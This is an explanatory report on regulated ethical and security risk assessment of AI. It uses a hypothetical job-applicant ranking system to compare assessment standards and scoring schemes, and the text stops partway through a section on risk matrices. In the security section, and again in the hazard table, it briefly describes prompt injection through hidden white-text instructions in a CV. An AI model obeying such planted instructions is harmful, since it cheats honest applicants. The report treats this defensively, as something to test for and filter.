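# Ethical and security risk assessment of AI systems as a regulated service

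## What is assessed and what counts as a risk

An ethical and security risk assessment of an AI system examines whom the system could harm or wrong, how someone could attack or misuse it, how serious each possibility is, and whether the system may go into use. Governments have begun to regulate this work as a service. China issued rules on AI ethics review and service centres in April 2026, and California passed laws on AI auditors that September. Assessors take their terms from product safety, computer security, law and moral philosophy, so the same word can mean different things in two assessments of the same system.

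Suppose that a government department wants to rank job applicants with a system built on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to generate text. Applicants upload their CVs to a website. The system gives each CV a score with a few lines of reasons, and recruiters invite applicants to interview, starting with the highest scores. *Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas, Lacey and Howard, 2025) notes that the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, lists employment among its high-risk uses.

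The assessor has to examine this whole arrangement, of which the language model is one part. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that a general-purpose model has too many possible applications for anyone to evaluate its risks in the abstract. Khlaaf proposes a method from self-driving cars, in which the developer writes down the conditions under which the system should work, its "operational design domain", and the assessor uses that description to look for hazards. For the department, these conditions might be CVs in English, for clerical posts, with a recruiter who sees the scores. Douglas and colleagues define an AI system more broadly, to include the people who affect it or whom it affects, and the laws and customs those people follow. An assessor who tested only the model would not discover that recruiters do not open CVs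 from the bottom half of the list.

### Hazard, harm and risk

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for committees that draft safety standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. That probability depends on people's exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event happens, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. The AI Act's definition of risk, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, has almost the same wording.

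One hazard is that the ranking system marks down CVs with gaps in employment. Applicants with such gaps are exposed to it, and the hazardous event is a low score for someone who could do the job. A recruiter who rereads low-scored CVs may still prevent the harm, as may an applicant who learns of the score in time to object. Two departments using the same software could therefore face quite different risks.

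Harm is harder to define. The ISO/IEC guide limits it to injury or damage to health, property or the environment, so a qualified applicant whom the department wrongly rejects has usually not been harmed under that definition. OPSS, the British product safety office, defines harm more broadly, to cover adverse impacts on individuals and businesses generally. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) proposes defining harm under the Act as any adverse effect on health, safety and fundamental rights. An assessment of a hiring system needs a similarly broad definition. It should treat harm as a bad effect on a person, a group, society or the environment, and a hazard as anything about a system or its use that could lead to a harm or a wrong.

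In an example close to the department's case, Khlaaf considers the hazard that a language model's output encodes bias in ways that disproportionately harm or benefit different groups. Khlaaf rates the severity as critical, because the bias may cause consequential errors for many individuals, and the likelihood as occasional, a probability between one in a thousand and one in ten. Severity also varies with the person. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) includes vulnerability among the factors that drive a risk, and a wrongful rejection does more harm to someone two years out of work than to someone with a good job.

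What counts as a risk also depends on whose losses the assessor considers. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) contrasts the AI Act, which focuses on people's health, safety and rights, with ISO's general risk vocabulary, in which risk concerns an organisation's objectives. A department that used ISO's definition could list lawsuits, bad press and slow hiring in its risk register and omit harm to applicants.

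Even engineering risk assessment involves a value judgment. In the ISO/IEC guide, an assessor first analyses risks and then evaluates whether they are tolerable, meaning acceptable in a given context under society's current values. Some risk, called residual risk, always remains after protective measures, and somebody has to accept or refuse it.

### Ethical risk

Ethical risk is the risk that someone wrongs people, for example by treating them unfairly, deceiving them or taking a decision out of their control, whether or not anyone breaks a law. It includes wrongs that cause no harm. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a reckless driver who hits nobody. In the department's case, suppose the website promises that a recruiter will read every application, and no recruiter does. An applicant who would have failed anyway has lost nothing, but the department has still deceived that person.

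BS 8611, a British standard on the ethical design of robots, defines ethical risk as the probability of ethical harm, which is anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being. IEEE 7000, an engineering standard for system design, refers instead to a risk to ethical values. Douglas and colleagues review both standards and base their own account on responsibility, defining an ethical risk as the possibility that a stakeholder in an AI system will fail an ethical responsibility towards another stakeholder. In their account, a person is *at* ethical risk if they depend on decisions about the system made by someone who may fail them.

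To apply the account, an assessor lists the stakeholders and their relation to the system. Recruiters are expert users, who operate the system but feel its effects only indirectly. Applicants are "prediction-recipients", who never use the system but are directly affected by its output. For each risk, the assessor then asks who decides about it, who benefits and who bears it. Here the department decides and benefits from cheaper shortlisting, while the applicants bear the risk of a bad score. Douglas and colleagues call this pattern a negative externality. It creates a moral hazard, because a decision-maker who is safe from the consequences may take risks more freely.

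Dependence of this kind is not always wrongful. It becomes domination when the stronger party can impose the risk arbitrarily, with no effective rules that both sides know. Douglas and colleagues compare the passengers of a robotaxi, who chose the ride, with other road users, who did not and can do little except campaign for a ban. Job applicants fall somewhere between, because they chose to apply, but those who want to work for the government have no other employer to turn to. Published criteria and a right to human review, with an official accountable for the ranking, would each limit the department's power over them.

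Accounts based on harm have a practical advantage because assessors can often count harms. They are harder to apply to the false promise on the website, which leaves no damage to count. One response is to classify every violation of a right as a psychological or social harm. The ethicist Reid Blackman, whom Douglas and colleagues cite, objects that this obscures the cases in which harm and wrong do not occur together.

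A rights-based account starts from a list of legally recognised rights, such as non-discrimination, data protection and an effective remedy. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) turned such a list into a form on which the assessor marks how likely each effect on people is and how grave it would be, from "moderate or minor harm" up to "catastrophic harm". The form therefore still uses a scale of harm to rate risks to rights. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, report the view that measuring the value of a fundamental right is contradictory. They argue that a rights-based assessment can use numbers if assessors also weigh the system's purpose and put severity first. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) shows that moral theories which give priority to different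 victims also lead to different evaluations of the same harm.

The responsibility account easily covers the false promise, since the department owes applicants a true description of how it chooses among them. It also helps the assessor identify who should answer questions. But it has no scale for rating risks, and people who disagree about what a department owes an applicant will disagree about the risk. It is also very broad, since Douglas and colleagues treat the hazards of a robotaxi on the road as ethical risks for its developer, and by that reasoning almost any hazard that somebody ought to have managed is an ethical risk. The account seems more useful for finding risks than for rating them.

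### Where security comes in

A security risk is the risk that someone attacks, manipulates or misuses the system, or that it exposes data or other systems. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, break the problem down into a valuable asset, an adversary who means to do damage, and a vulnerability the adversary can exploit. The defender tries to preserve confidentiality, integrity (nobody has tampered with the asset) and availability. Khlaaf distinguishes security work, which protects the system from its surroundings, from safety work, which protects the surroundings from the system.

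Some events are both security and ethical risks. If an intruder copies the department's stored CVs, the breach exposes confidential data, and the department fails the people who trusted it with their addresses, work histories and perhaps a note about a disability. An applicant might also hide an instruction in white text in a CV, telling the model to rank it first. This is prompt injection, which means putting instructions into material that the model should only read. If it works, an honest applicant loses an interview.

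Ethical and security risks can also occur separately. Lin and colleagues mention a medical system that is secure against data breaches but unsafe because of its biases. The department's system could likewise keep out every intruder and still mark down women who took time off to raise children. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) gives a general reason: security in computing means enforcing a policy that divides a system's states into authorised and unauthorised ones. Unfair scoring is therefore not a security breach if the policy's drafters did not think to forbid it. Conversely, theft of the vendor's model is a serious security failure that may hardly affect the applicants.

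Reducing ethical risk can increase security risk, and vice versa. The department owes rejected applicants some explanation, but an exact account of the scoring helps people game it. Lin and colleagues also describe this tension between transparency and security. A team that handles only ethics or only security will probably miss it.

### Kinds of assessment, and who performs them

Bogen (2025) observes in *Assessing AI* that people often use the terms auditing, impact assessment, red teaming and assurance interchangeably. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of work, defines most of the terms below more strictly, but it does not include impact assessment.

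| Term | Meaning | In the department's case |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | A structured study, usually before use, of whom a system may affect and how | Officials work out which applicants the ranking could disadvantage |
| Audit | A check against stated criteria that ends in a reported conclusion | An auditor compares shortlisting rates for men and women with a set limit |
| Conformity assessment | A demonstration that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements | The vendor shows that the system meets the legal requirements for high-risk AI |
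| Certification | A third party's written statement that something meets requirements | An outside body issues a certificate for the system |
| Accreditation | Formal recognition that an assessing body is competent | A national authority examines the body that issues the certificates |

An impact assessment can find a problem that nobody had named, because it does not need criteria set in advance. An audit checks a system against such criteria, so a system can pass while causing harm that the criteria don't cover. According to Computer Weekly's report on categories from a British government centre, impact assessments are done to anticipate a system's effects, and impact evaluations to study them afterwards. Red teaming, in which testers act as an adversary would, can be used in any of these exercises. Bogen points out that a red team looking for unknown harms needs a broad mix of people who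 are free to test as they choose, while one testing a particular safeguard may do better with specialists.

In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, conformity assessment is the umbrella term for testing, inspection, certification and accreditation. The AI Act's definition, in *Article 3* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), is narrower, covering only the Act's own requirements for high-risk systems. A certificate is not in itself a legal guarantee. Accreditation attests to the assessor's competence, not to the quality of a given AI system.

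The same vocabulary sorts assessments by who performs them. An assessment is first-party if the vendor tests its own product or hires a consultant it controls to do so. If the department checks the product before buying it, the assessment is second-party, because the department has an interest as a user. A third party is independent of the provider and has no such interest. These labels depend on what is being assessed, so when the department reviews its own use of the rankings, that review is first-party. Bogen treats independence as a matter of degree and looks at who controls the choice of systems, the questions and the disclosure of findings. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties group, holds that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest, but adds that it remains very hard to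 build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

### What makes the service regulated

The United Kingdom has an AI assurance market with little regulation. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in this market, which was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024, and says the quality of what they sell is unclear. It nevertheless concludes that setting up a regulated industry body immediately may be premature.

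Law can intervene in such a market in three ways, which a country may adopt separately. The first is to require the assessment. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The AI Act requires public authorities to study the effects on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system, according to the legal introduction *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*, though the dates when such duties apply have since changed.

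The law can also set the assessment method. ISO/IEC defines a "scheme" as a set of rules that specifies the object of assessment, the requirements and the procedure. Without a scheme, whoever must do the assessment decides much of this themselves. Gasiola and colleagues found that the AI Act requires risk assessments but that the Commission had not presented a specific way to calculate risk. They warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose or apply a method so that their systems fall into a lower risk class.

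Finally, law can restrict who may sell the service, as many countries do with dentistry and legal advice. China's service centres, California's auditor laws and the EU's designated assessment bodies are all relevant to such restrictions. In *AI Auditing*, Farley and Lansang (2025) want government to require audits and professional auditors to carry them out.

### The hiring system from scope to follow-up

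The procedure in the ISO/IEC guide fits the department's case with small changes. The team first defines the scope, which covers who will use the system, who else it affects, what it is for, and what misuse is predictable from people's ordinary behaviour. Such misuse includes a hurried recruiter treating the score as the decision, or a manager using the system to rank staff for promotion.

Next the team looks for hazards at every stage, from installation and the upload page to the deletion of old CVs. It rates how likely and how severe each resulting harm or wrong would be, and runs tests where a guess is not enough. For example, it might compare the scores of paired CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, while a red team plants hidden instructions in other CVs.

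If a risk is not tolerable, the guide sets an order for reducing it: change the design first, then add protective devices, and rely on information for users last, since users may ignore it. The department could remove names and dates of birth before the model processes a CV, add a filter for hidden text, have a recruiter read every CV that scores low, and only then write guidance for recruiters. If the residual risk is then acceptable for clerical posts but not for senior ones, where the tests covered too few CVs, the department approves the system only for clerical posts and for one recruitment round.

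From that round on, the department keeps records of scores, complaints and overturned rankings, and repeats the assessment at intervals. It must also repeat the tests if the vendor replaces the underlying model, because the old results apply to a different system.

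## Listing the ethical hazards

Before the department can rate or test anything, its assessment team needs a list of hazards. Nobody will test for a hazard that is not on the list. The team could follow the engineering standards BS 8611 or IEEE 7000, the newer guidance in ISO/IEC 42005, or the questions in Article 27 of the AI Act. All four start from a description of the system and its use, but they lead to noticeably different lists.

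### From a description to hazards

The team first collects documents. Under the AI Act, the vendor (the "provider") must tell the department (the "deployer") how accurate the system is, how it performs for particular groups and what foreseeable misuse may endanger rights, according to *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). The team also collects the sales brochure, because the Act's definition of a system's intended purpose covers uses that the provider describes in promotional material as well as in the instructions (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The department can supply the text of the application website, its guidance to recruiters and complaints from earlier rounds.

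The Act's definition of foreseeable misuse covers misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems, as well as from predictable human behaviour. This helps identify hazards in hiring, where some applicants write their CVs with a chatbot and a language model might score those CVs higher than ones people wrote unaided.

The team then lists the people whom the system may affect. These include applicants and recruiters, but also people who are easier to forget, such as referees whose names and phone numbers appear in CVs and people who never apply because the upload page does not work with their screen reader.

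Scenarios show how the system could affect these people. Suppose a woman who spent four years caring for her father uploads her CV. The model treats the career gap as inexperience and ranks her in the bottom half of the list. The recruiter stops reading before reaching her name, and she gets a rejection email with no reasons. This scenario contains at least three hazards: the scoring of gaps, the recruiter's habit of not reading the whole list, and the lack of an explanation she could challenge.

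Consultation can add scenarios that the team would not have thought of. FRA spoke to both providers and parents about software that assesses children's reading. One provider treated accents as a matter of accuracy, to be handled by testing the software with speakers of different first languages. A parent worried that the software might impose a standardised way of speaking on children who grow up with a dialect, a hazard that more accurate speech recognition would not remove.

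### BS 8611 and a robot teddy bear

The 2016 edition of BS 8611 gives designers a list of 20 ethical hazards in four groups (societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental), with advice on reducing each risk and checking that the measure works. The societal hazards include deception, loss of privacy, addiction and loss of employment.

In *RoboTed*, Winfield and Winkle (2020) applied this approach to an imaginary smart toy of the same name. The toy recognises its owner's face, responds to hugs, tells stories and crawls. It converses through a cloud chatbot, and parents can watch, listen and speak through it remotely. Winfield and Winkle looked for physical, psychological, privacy and security, and environmental hazards, and found 13.

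Most of the hazards follow from a feature in the description. A crawling toy can trip people, and a camera connected to the internet gives a hacker something to steal or control. The friendly chatbot may lead a child to believe that the bear has feelings for her. The remote "child minder" function creates a less obvious problem, because the child may not know whether her parents are listening. She might tell the bear a secret when they are listening, or confide something she wants them to know when they are not. Parents might also come to rely on the function to look after the child, so Winfield and Winkle recommend removing it. They also suggest exploring a function that makes the bear "sleep" to address obsessive play.

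Five of the 13 hazards were not in the standard's list, including weak security, the lack of a log for investigating accidents, and parts that nobody can repair. Winfield and Winkle accept that the process is subjective and may miss hazards. Their own list omits the possibility that the manufacturer exploits a child's recordings. The privacy entry covers only theft of the recordings, though the proposed remedy, deleting them immediately, would help in both cases.

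The department would have to adapt the standard. The trade article *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* reports that the 2016 edition did not address "non-embodied autonomous systems", which would include CV-ranking software. The standard's publisher, BSI (2023), still presents the current edition as guidance on robots, though it revised parts of it to help users identify ethical risks. Some entries carry over easily, such as deception, which covers the website's false promise that a recruiter reads every application.

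### IEEE 7000 starts from values

Under IEEE 7000, published in 2021, the team asks what people value before asking what could go wrong. The team describes how the system will operate and identifies its direct and indirect stakeholders. It then asks them or their representatives about the benefits and harms of widespread use (utilitarianism), the system's effects on people's character (virtue ethics), and the principles they feel bound to uphold (duty ethics). The team may also draw on ethical traditions local to the place of use.

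The organisation groups the answers under core values, ranks these values and turns them into design requirements. For example, applicants might say they want a fair hearing. The department could then require a recruiter to open every application before the system sends a rejection. The matching hazard is anything that would prevent this, such as a target of 200 applications a day.

This method can find wrongs that leave no visible damage, and slow changes in the people who use a system. A recruiter who follows scores for three years may lose the ability to judge a CV without them. The results depend heavily on who takes part and how well the facilitator runs the discussion. The ranking can also push a minority's concern down the list.

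### ISO/IEC 42005 documents the whole system

ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on impact assessment for organisations that develop or use AI. It covers how to manage the process, including when to assess, who is responsible and which sensitive uses need closer scrutiny. It also suggests documenting the system's purpose, its intended and unintended uses, its data and models, the setting in which it will operate, and the people it may affect directly or indirectly. The assessor records the reasonably foreseeable benefits and harms to those people, along with the effects of system failure and misuse.

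The result is a broad record that links parts of the system to effects on people. For the hiring system, the team might find under data that the vendor tuned the model on past hiring decisions, in which men had an advantage. Under setting, it might find that the department also recruits in a second language, in which the vendor never tested the model. Under the guidance, the organisation decides how deeply to investigate each entry, so a careless team can fill in every heading and learn little.

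### Article 27 of the AI Act

Article 27 is the only one of the four that creates a legal duty. Before first using a high-risk system, certain deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment that contains:

- a description of the processes in which they will use the system, in line with its intended purpose
- the period and frequency of use
- the categories of people and groups likely to be affected
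- the specific risks of harm to those people, taking the provider's information into account
- a description of how human oversight will work
- the measures to take if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaint mechanisms

The duty to do the assessment applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, except critical infrastructure. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A government department that uses software to rank job applicants must therefore do the assessment, while a supermarket chain that uses the same software generally need not.

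The 2026 amendments left the six items unchanged. According to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a deployer may now refer to its data protection impact assessment, or copy parts of it, where the assessment already meets one of the duties. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act, must provide a template questionnaire. The duty now applies from 2 December 2027. Systems for public authorities that are already in service by then have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly.

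The European Commission is accepting comments on a draft of the template until 15 January 2027, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, and deployers will have to use the final version. None of the six items requires deployers to consult the people affected. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, criticises the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards, and calls for active participation. Deployers who want to do more than the legal minimum can use ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which divides the work into five phases and addresses public authorities in particular.

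### One hiring system under four methods

The table below lists eight hazards of the hiring system and gives an estimate of whether a competent team would find each one using only one method. The estimates are based on the questions in each method, and no trial has confirmed them.

| Hazard | BS 8611 | IEEE 7000 | ISO/IEC 42005 | Article 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system marks down career breaks | Possible | Likely | Likely | Likely |
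| The website falsely promises that a recruiter reads every application | Likely | Likely | Possible | Possible |
| Recruiters treat the score as the decision | Possible | Possible | Likely | Likely |
| Rejected applicants have no way to object | Possible | Possible | Possible | Likely |
| An applicant hides instructions to the model in a CV | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | Possible |
| Recruiters lose the ability to judge CVs alone | Unlikely | Likely | Possible | Unlikely |
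| Many employers buy the same software, and it rejects the same people everywhere | Unlikely | Possible | Possible | Unlikely |
| Running the model uses a lot of electricity | Likely | Possible | Possible | Unlikely |

Article 27 explicitly covers complaint mechanisms, which makes it useful for finding problems with how applicants can object. It is poor at finding problems caused by shared software, since each deployer describes only its own processes. An applicant wrongly rejected by one employer can apply to another, but this helps little if the second employer uses the same ranking. IEEE 7000's question about widespread use could expose this problem.

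A department doing an Article 27 assessment could learn about the risk of hidden instructions from the provider's information on foreseeable misuse. If the provider leaves that risk out, the department may never think of it. A team that starts from a list of values would probably miss it too, unless someone on the team knew about security.

The methods also differ in what they count as a problem. Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, distinguishes between a system's consistency with the ethical values of the groups it operates among and with individuals' rights. Applicants may find it degrading for a machine to score them even when no right is at stake. A team following IEEE 7000 would record that objection, while an Article 27 assessment could reasonably leave it out.

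### What assessors notice and overlook

Between summer 2024 and early 2025, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) held 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts about AI in asylum, education, employment, policing and prisons, and public benefits. None of the providers or deployers interviewed assessed fundamental rights in a structured way.

In employment, they focused on discrimination. Collectively, they also raised privacy, data protection, equality between men and women, disability and, indirectly, the right to an effective remedy. FRA's analysis added six more rights: freedom of thought and religion, the freedom to choose an occupation, the rights of older people, workers' right to information, collective bargaining, and access to job placement services. Part of this difference comes from using different names for similar hazards. For example, one deployer mentioned age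 bias, which is much the same hazard as FRA's entry on older people.

People nevertheless tended to omit the right closest to their work. Nobody in employment mentioned the right to engage in work, nobody in education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. Perhaps they assume that the system serves the right in question.

People also disagreed about the risks of the same kind of system. The deployer of a tool that assesses prisoners' risks told FRA that audits had found no bias, and saw no other specific effect on rights. An expert said the tool appeared to assign higher risk levels to Roma prisoners and could support decisions on conditional release. When prompted, the provider of a dialect-detection system for asylum cases saw no risk to the right to asylum, but later indicated that the system's evidence might influence the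 decision. An expert described a scenario the provider had missed, in which the system fails to recognise a dialect and officials presume the applicant is lying.

FRA's interviews cannot show which method produces the fullest list, because FRA did not give several teams the same description and count what each one found. Even specialists seem likely to differ somewhat, since Mantelero warns EU-funded researchers that very similar projects may well get different ethics assessments.

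### Checklists and absent people

Prompts can help assessors identify ethical hazards. When prompted, one deployer in education told FRA that it was relevant to examine the system's effects on children's rights. Several interviewees asked for a template or checklist. Official versions are becoming common and include Canada's questionnaire, the Council of Europe's HUDERIA method and the six criteria in China's review rules.

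Prompts also influence which hazards a team notices. European organisations have years of practice with data protection impact assessments, and interviewees in most areas readily raised data protection as a risk. Available data may have a similar effect. One provider of hiring software told FRA that it uses nationality to look for ethnic bias because CVs often do not state ethnicity. Employers usually cannot collect data on religion or sexual orientation, so a team that lists only what it can measure will omit bias on those grounds.

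Even a long checklist can miss hazards. One expert's organisation asks about 50 fundamental rights, but first excludes those that seem irrelevant to the system. This saves time but can remove a whole category by mistake. A hiring team might strike out freedom of religion because the application form has no question about religion, although a CV may mention voluntary work at a mosque. The team would do better to write its own scenarios first and then use the checklist to look for gaps.

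People who gave up at the upload page are harder to consult than the department's recruiters, because the department has no contact with them. Trade unions, disability organisations and job centres can speak for some of these people. Winfield and Winkle advise designers to involve users of different ages, genders and ethnic backgrounds, with psychologists or social scientists to ask the right questions and interpret the answers. They also recommend continuing the consultation as the product changes.

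Even a small consultation may be worthwhile. FRA spoke to only six jobseekers, far too few to represent applicants in general. Most raised discrimination, as the providers had. Two were concerned about how companies handle their data and thought applicants should be able to decide whether it is used to train AI. The department should add that hazard to the table above, which omits it. Participants in *Who Owns The Robot?* raised inappropriate attachment to wellbeing robots and misuse of personal data, hazards similar to those on the RoboTed list.

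### Systems with no fixed use

All four methods work best when the team can say what a system is for. A ranking tool mainly ranks applicants, but the language model inside it can also write rejection letters, summarise interviews and answer questions about applicants. If the vendor adds a chat box, a recruiter might ask which applicants are likely to take parental leave. The team could not have found that hazard from any description of the ranking function.

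Assessing one deployment at a time, as Khlaaf recommends, makes the task manageable because the department can describe the uses it permits and disable the rest. This is less effective when staff need a general assistant, because its purpose is so broad that almost any request falls within it. Article 27 is a particular problem here because it requires deployers to describe a system's use "in line with its intended purpose", and the description may omit uses that nobody intended.

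The team can partly compensate by starting from what the system can do. A system that can infer personal traits from text creates a privacy hazard whatever the recruiter asks. The team can also review a sample of real requests after launch and add the hazards it finds. Article 27 requires the deployer to update its assessment when any of the six items changes, but the department will notice a new use only if somebody checks how recruiters use the system.

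## Scoring ethical risks

The department's team has a list of hazards and too little time to treat them all with equal care, so it rates them to decide which to tackle first. In a regulated assessment, the rating can also determine whether an outside expert must review the system, whether a person must make the final decision, and who must approve the launch.

Article 27 of the AI Act requires deployers to describe risks but provides no scale for rating them, so deployers have to find one elsewhere. Canadian officials score a whole system with a single questionnaire. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, recommends grading each possible effect on each affected group. Under British guidance, departments score each risk by multiplying its likelihood by its impact.

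### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make or support an administrative decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's current guide, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dates from May 2026. Officials answer 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The answers to the risk questions add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points.

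| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Examples of what officials must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Why automate, and does the project serve disadvantaged groups? |
| System | 9 | 17 | What can the system do, and who developed it? |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Can it explain its outputs, and does it keep learning in use? |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | What kind of decision does it make or support? |
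| Impact | 20 | 52 | How could it affect rights, dignity, health or income, and for how long? |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Does it use personal information, and what reduces bias in the data? |

The maximum mitigation score is 77 points. Consultation accounts for 10, and the other 67 cover data quality, privacy and procedural fairness, which includes audit trails and a way for people to challenge a decision.

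Officials then work out the current score, which determines the level. If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, the current score equals the raw score. If it is 80% or more, they deduct 15% of the raw score. They express the result as a percentage of the maximum. Level I (little to no impact) runs from 0% to 25%, Level II (moderate) from 26% to 50%, Level III (high) from 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) from 76% to 100%.

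Suppose the department borrowed this questionnaire for its ranking system and scored 98 points out of 169, or 58%, which would put the system at Level III. With 62 of the 77 mitigation points, just over 80%, the department could take the deduction, lowering the score to 49.3% and moving the system to Level II. With 61 mitigation points, it would get no deduction and the system would stay at Level III. A system with a raw score of 60% would remain at Level III even with full marks for mitigation, because the deduction would lower its score only to 51%.

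The deduction therefore changes the impact level only for systems just above a boundary, with raw scores up to about 29%, 59% or 88%. No system can drop by more than one level. This limit is sensible because departments still have a reason to build safeguards early but can't turn a very high-impact system into a low-impact one on paper. The all-or-nothing threshold is harder to defend, because a department with 79% of the mitigation points gets the same current score as one with none.

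When officials do not know the answer to a question, the Secretariat tells them to select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since nobody gets credit for a safeguard they cannot describe, but for risk questions it can understate the risk. If a vendor will not say what data its model uses, the department may get a lower risk score than if the vendor had disclosed it, and data is the area with the most points.

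### The duties at each level

The level determines what the department must do under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. These are some of the duties that varied by level before the government amended the directive in June 2025:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
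| Final decision | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | A person must decide | A person must decide |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with a check that staff completed them |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

The deputy head is the most senior civil servant in a department, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers. Other duties also become stricter at higher levels. At Level I, a department publishes a general explanation of common results, while at higher levels it must give reasons to each person it refuses. Some duties apply at every level, such as consulting the department's lawyers and monitoring outcomes.

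The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that the 2025 amendments strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, so the details in the table may have changed. According to the 2026 guide, the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the level.

Under the duties in the table, the ranking system's drop from 58% to 49.3% would mean that the department no longer needed a person to make the final decision or its most senior official to approve the launch. The department could have earned the deduction with audit trails, privacy measures and an appeals process, none of which requires a recruiter to read a CV.

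Many systems score well below these boundaries. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps officials manage a backlog of claims show a raw score of 30 points and a mitigation score of 29, on an older version of the questionnaire. The system was at Level I, so the department did not have to commission a peer review or notify the public.

Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, and they publish the second result. Publication is a useful check because departments are assessing their own projects, and it lets outsiders who know enough about the system compare the answers with what it does.

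### HUDERIA's four variables

The Council of Europe's method, HUDERIA, covers risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A committee of the organisation adopted it in November 2024, and it is not legally binding. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) adds lists of risk factors and of areas where problems may arise. Assessors use these to map the possible effects of a system, then judge each effect by four variables:

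- **Scale** is how serious the harm would be, including for people who would suffer it more acutely than others.
- **Scope** covers how many people the system affects and over what period.
- **Reversibility** is how far, and with how much effort, someone could restore those people to their earlier situation.
- **Probability** is how likely the effect is.

Scale, scope and reversibility together make up severity. The department's team might consider applicants whom the system marks down for a career break. Scale is high for someone who has been out of work for two years. Scope depends on how many applicants have such gaps and how many recruitment rounds use the system. The harm becomes harder to reverse with time. A recruiter can reconsider an application until someone else has the job, but after that the department can offer little more than an apology and an invitation to apply again. The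 team can estimate probability from tests.

Scope also includes a group's level of exposure, the proportion of its members whom the system adversely affects. This matters for small groups. If 12 of 1,000 applicants use a screen reader and none of the 12 can upload a CV, the fault affects 1.2% of applicants but all screen reader users.

The Council of Europe lets the authorities or the project team choose how to combine the four variables. They may use a formula, a matrix or a set of rules. It suggests that any method take account of grave effects on a few people as well as mild effects on many. An earlier proposal, the 2022 assurance framework, had fixed grades. The flexible version suits more countries and kinds of system, but two teams could agree on all four variables and still give the same system different overall ratings.

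HUDERIA also has "zero questions", which teams answer before they commit to building or using a system. One is whether existing technologies and processes are better suited to solving the problem, given the risks that AI would add. For the department, the alternative might be to hire two more recruiters and shorten the application form. Scoring the ranking system would not reveal that option, because a score describes only the proposed system.

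Ukraine piloted the method in 2024 and 2025. According to Leslie and Klymchuk's *From Treaty to Practice*, the Ministry of Digital Transformation paired each participating company with a mentor with a legal focus. The products included a video analytics platform, a career-planning tool, a fitness app and software that fills in doctors' reports. Participants asked for basic training in human rights, which the organisers gave them, and for more concrete examples for judging how severe a risk was for each group of people.

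The request for examples is the most informative result because it suggests that product teams could not confidently grade severity from definitions of scale and scope alone. The pilot is otherwise weak evidence about the ratings. Leslie belongs to one of the institutions that developed HUDERIA, Klymchuk advises the Ukrainian government, and they report neither the ratings nor any comparison between teams. In August 2025 the ministry nevertheless added HUDERIA to its AI sandbox, which supports selected start-ups.

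The tools for applying the method are still in development. At a February 2026 meeting, practitioners discussed how usable the lists of risk factors were and considered an online tool (Council of Europe, *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance*, 2026).

### Risk matrices and Cox's critique

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. An assessor places each risk in a cell, and the cell's colour or number gives its priority. In the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), which is guidance for public sector teams, both scales run from 1 to 5, and the risk score is likelihood multiplied by severity. A likelihood of 1 means a probability below 5%, 2 means 5% to 20%, 3 means 20% to 50%, 4 means 50% to 80%, and 5 means more than 80%.

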